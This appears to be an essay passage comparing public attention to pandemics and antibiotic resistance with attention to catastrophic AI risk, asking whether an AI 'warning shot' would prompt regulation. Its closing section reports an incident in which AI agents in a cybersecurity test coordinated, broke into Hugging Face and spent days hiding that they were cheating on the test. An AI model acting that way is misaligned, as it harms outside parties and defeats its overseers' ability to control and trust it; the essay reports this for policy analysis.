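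The cycle repeated with Ebola, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. The World Bank created a $500 million Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank, called a key innovation. But the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) reported that an expert group had found most countries still not adequately prepared. The facility paid out about $196 million for covid in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world, and the bank closed the facility in 2021.

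Preparing for pandemics would have been cheap. The World Bank estimated that most countries needed to spend an average of $1.69 per person per year to reach an acceptable level of preparedness. For all eight billion people, that is about $13.5 billion a year, and the losses from SARS alone equaled nearly four years of that spending. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares preparedness spending of around $10 billion a year with pandemic losses in the trillions.

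Public worry also rose and fell with outbreaks. In November 2014, 17 percent of Americans told Gallup that Ebola was the country's most urgent health problem, almost as many as named the cost of healthcare, although the disease had killed hardly anyone in the United States. A year later, almost nobody named it. More people expressed concern when pollsters asked about the danger directly. During the Ebola outbreak, 52 percent told Pew that disease outbreaks were a major threat, and 79 percent said so in March 2020 (Sonnemaker and Gal, *Americans see infectious diseases as a bigger threat than terrorism*).

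### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on why Americans lose interest in problems they have not solved. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
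3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in giving up something they benefit from.
4. Interest fades as people become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about the problem.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created in the second stage often carry on.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and is not exciting in itself. AI has the first two features, since few people have suffered serious harm from it and many find it useful. But new models and discoveries keep it in the news, so people could stay interested in AI while losing interest in its catastrophic risks.

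The cycle is more a description than an explanation. Downs gave reasons why interest fades, but the model doesn't predict how long each stage lasts, so almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit it.

### Concern and spending after covid

Covid's public salience fell quickly. In April 2020, 45 percent of Americans named it as the country's most important problem when Gallup asked an open-ended question, but by spring 2022 fewer than 10 percent did. Over the same two years, the share who told Pew that infectious disease was a major threat fell from 76 to 57 percent, according to TechNewsLit. By 2024, only 20 percent considered the coronavirus a major threat to the health of the US population, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View the Coronavirus, COVID-19 Vaccines Amid Declining Levels of Concern*.

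Concern about the next pandemic held up better. In a Gallup poll of 5,876 adults in February 2025, 58 percent worried that another would happen in their lifetime, about the same as a year earlier (Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025)). In a 2026 survey by a group that campaigns for medical research, 72 percent were very or somewhat concerned (Research!America's *How concerned are you that there will be another pandemic* (2026)). The two polls used different wording, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't show that concern rose.

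That 72 percent is almost the same as the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, even though the first danger has killed more than a million Americans and the second has killed nobody. Either an imagined disaster can worry as many people as a remembered one, or this kind of question is so easy to say yes to that the answers can't show a difference.

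The Biden administration proposed far more spending on pandemic preparedness than Congress approved. In September 2021 it proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. The large spending bill that the House passed that November included roughly $10 billion for public health and preparedness, but the bill died in the Senate. In 2022 the administration asked for $88 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness that December, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025.

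More happened internationally. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind. But countries can't ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. They missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged them to finish what they had started.

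In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). One of the agreement's architects warned about the delays that month (Health Policy Watch (2026), in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). Countries now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO (2026), in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), more than seven years after covid began. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, will not be part of the deal.

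Diplomats and health officials have at least kept negotiating the agreement after most voters lost interest, much as Downs expected of institutions created while people were alarmed.

### Why the attention did not last

The simplest explanation is that vaccines and earlier infections made covid much less deadly, so people had good reason to worry less about it. But that doesn't explain why preparing for a different pandemic also lost priority.

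Fatigue may explain part of the decline in concern. People who had lived through lockdowns, school closures and daily death counts might not want to think about another pandemic. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that the share of people who saw infectious disease as a major threat had fallen since 2022 in nearly every high-income country it surveyed. In Germany it fell from 49 to 28 percent. American party politics can't have caused the declines in other countries, but fatigue and a shrinking danger both could have.

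Fatigue is a poor explanation for the failure to fund pandemic preparedness, because the House cut the money in autumn 2021, when covid was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Preparedness had to compete with childcare, climate and healthcare in the same bill, and no one could identify beforehand who would benefit from preventing the next outbreak.

Party division explains who stayed worried. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 78 percent of Democrats worried about another pandemic, compared with 34 percent of Republicans (Sharyl Attkisson, *(GALLUP) 59% say Covid is over, but many fear new pandemic*, 2025). Opinions about the country's readiness also depend on who governs it. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that between January 2025 and June 2026 the share of Republicans who thought the government was more prepared for a pandemic rose from 44 to 56 percent, while the share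 of Democrats who thought it was less prepared rose by 40 percentage points.

Distrust of health agencies probably affects spending more than worry does. People can fear the next pandemic and still not want to give more money to officials they think mishandled the last one. Health Populi's *COVID-19 Further Splits American Society as Trust Continues to Erode* (2025) warned that falling trust in public health officials could make another emergency more likely. Despite this distrust, most Americans want more preparation, at least when the question doesn't mention the cost. In 2026, 55 percent said the Trump administration and Congress were not doing enough to prepare (Research!America's *To the best of your knowledge, are the Trump administration and Congress* (2026)).

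An AI disaster could likewise make political agreement on AI safety harder. Few partisans cared about pandemic policy before Covid, but Democrats and Republicans now disagree sharply about it. The same could happen to AI safety if people blamed a catastrophe on one party's policies.

### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics when the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the others to multiply. The broader term, antimicrobial resistance (AMR), also covers viruses and fungi. Every use of an antibiotic adds a little to resistance, so nobody can say which prescription led to a particular death. AMR is what the Kaspersons called a global elusive hazard.

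Researchers count deaths linked to antibiotic resistance in two ways. "Associated" deaths are all those involving a drug-resistant infection, while "attributable" deaths are only those that would have been avoided if the same infection had responded to drugs. A large 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that there were 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021, including 1.14 million attributable deaths, and forecast that attributable deaths would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

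Whether resistance appears deadlier than covid depends on which deaths are counted. Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, note that resistance was associated with 4.95 million deaths in 2019, more than the 3.3 million from covid in 2020. Counting only the deaths that resistance caused gives 1.27 million in 2019, less than half the covid figure. Voters hardly mention resistance, even though the lower count is still very large.

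Many people have heard of antibiotic resistance but misunderstand it. In 2015 the WHO surveyed nearly 10,000 people in 12 countries, and about three quarters thought it meant that the body becomes resistant to the drugs. People who believe this may think only heavy users of antibiotics are at risk, but resistant bacteria can infect anyone.

### What to call it

Krockow and colleagues tested whether the names for drug resistance were part of the problem. They surveyed 237 people in the United States in 2020 and a representative sample of 924 in the United Kingdom in 2021. Participants saw 40 health terms, including six names for drug resistance, and rated from 1 to 7 how much risk each one suggested. They also rated how concrete, familiar, and easy to understand and pronounce each term was. After a vocabulary test, which gave them time to forget, they saw a list of 80 terms and marked the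 ones they remembered.

These are the British results:

| Name | Average risk rating | Remembered by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.88 | 82% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.69 | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.60 | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 5.14 | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.93 | 83% |
| AMR | 4.13 | 81% |

Of the 40 terms rated for risk, "cancer" scored 6.65, while "AMR", the abbreviation experts use for antimicrobial resistance, was among the lowest. Krockow and colleagues concluded that the problem urgently needs a new name, and that "antibiotic resistance" is the best of the current ones overall.

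The results give little support to the idea that a name has to bring a picture to mind. "Superbugs" is arguably the most vivid of the six names, but people rated it as less risky than "drug-resistant infections". Krockow and colleagues also examined why people differed in how risky they rated each of the two best-performing names. In both countries, people who found a name more familiar associated it with more risk. How concrete they found it made no significant difference after accounting for the other ratings. Because this analysis compared different people's reactions to the same name, a more concrete name might still do better.

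Participants rated Ebola as very risky and drug resistance as much less so, although resistance kills far more people. Krockow and colleagues also thought this showed that the public had misjudged the dangers. But participants who gave Ebola a high rating may have been thinking of how likely it is to kill someone who catches it. In the early rating studies, too, laypeople meant more than annual deaths by "risk".

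A better name may not change much. A later trial, *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension*, found that 7 percentage points more people remembered "antibiotic resistance" than "AMR". "Superbugs" did worse than "AMR", the reverse of the result above. None of the names made people significantly less likely to say they would ask for antibiotics for a cold-like illness, which is the behaviour health campaigns most want to change. "Accumulative AI risk" is at least as unfamiliar as "antimicrobial resistance", but these results suggest campaigners shouldn't expect too much from renaming it.

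### Policy without public demand

Antibiotic resistance has received more political attention than its public profile would suggest, mostly thanks to officials and scientists. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, called it a catastrophic threat in 2013 and pressed the British government to treat it as a national risk. David Cameron, the prime minister, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem. In his final report in 2016, O'Neill warned that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy $100 trillion in total. Other researchers criticised the estimate as unreliable, but ministers and diplomats quoted it often.

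WHO members adopted a global action plan on antibiotic resistance in 2015, and the UN General Assembly held high-level meetings on it in 2016 and 2024. At the 2024 meeting, countries set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10 percent by 2030. Some policies have worked. The European Union banned the use of antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster in 2006, and British sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by more than half between 2014 and 2022.

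Money has been harder to get. Few companies develop new antibiotics, because doctors save the best ones for emergencies and sales are low. The PASTEUR Act, a bipartisan American bill first introduced in 2020, would have paid companies for making useful antibiotics available, however few doses they sold. Congress did not pass it in that session or in either of the next two.

This is the quiet politics that Culpepper described, and it resembles how California and New York came to regulate catastrophic AI risk. Experts can get plans, targets and reporting rules adopted without much help from voters, but they struggle when a policy needs billions of dollars or threatens a powerful industry. A measured death toll helped persuade officials to act on antibiotic resistance, but it did not make resistance an election issue. Adding up the harms of accumulative AI risk may also fail to win public attention,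 though the total could still help persuade officials.

### Would an AI warning shot settle the politics?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an alarming AI incident that falls short of killing everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*).

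*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 essay, argues that an AI disaster would lead to curbs on research. It rejects the comparison with covid because people saw the pandemic as a natural event and had nobody obvious to punish. After Three Mile Island, people could blame an industry, and opponents of nuclear power used the accident to win rules that made new reactors too expensive to build. People could also blame a company for an AI disaster, probably one that many already disliked. A commenter added that rules on AI would be easier to pass than pandemic spending because restricting an industry costs the government little.

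The argument about blame is persuasive, and it fits the protests in New Jersey over radioactive soil. But the essay overstates the effect of Three Mile Island. American utilities had cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident sped up that decline. AI companies, by contrast, have soaring investment and hundreds of millions of users.

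Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky are more doubtful in "Will there be warning shots?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any AI that causes a survivable disaster to be much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, so people could learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say they needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

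They also point out that covid did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. They concede that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research. They note that a shock can produce a drastic response that has little to do with its cause, as when the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Some officials had already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them the chance.

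*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for a useful warning. Two are that it is likely to happen and that it happens early enough to matter. The other six can be applied to past events. The entries in this table are judgements, and the last column covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Covid | Hugging Face |
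| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visceral | Yes, though it killed nobody immediately | Extremely | Weakly, as the victim was a company |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes, for the public | Yes, for most people | Yes, for most people |
| Clear cause | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Backlash against the source | Yes | Much of it hit health officials instead | Some |
| Policy ready | Yes, with a movement behind it | Yes, but expensive | Partly |

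Covid was by far the most vivid of the three and arguably did the least to restrain its suspected source. The essay makes a similar point about cyberattacks. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little impression on people outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment but caused petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House got involved. Disruption to daily life seems to have mattered more than how sophisticated the attack was.

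The Hugging Face breach is the closest thing to a real test so far. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity test. Around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter said the agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. "These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators.

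Within days of the incident becoming public, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would make leading companies build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). But at the hearing two months after the incident, witnesses were still asking for new laws, and senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China get ahead. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate freely.

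The incident shows that a clear case of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes can get quick attention from Congress without settling what to do. It is too early to say that this warning failed, because the Oil Pollution Act took more than a year to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The incident hurt nobody, so it can't show how governments would respond to an AI disaster with many victims.

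Another essay, *Warning shots*, argues that no disaster is needed before governments will act on AI. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. That example also shows that such understanding can turn out badly, because the first governments to grasp the danger responded by racing to build the bomb.
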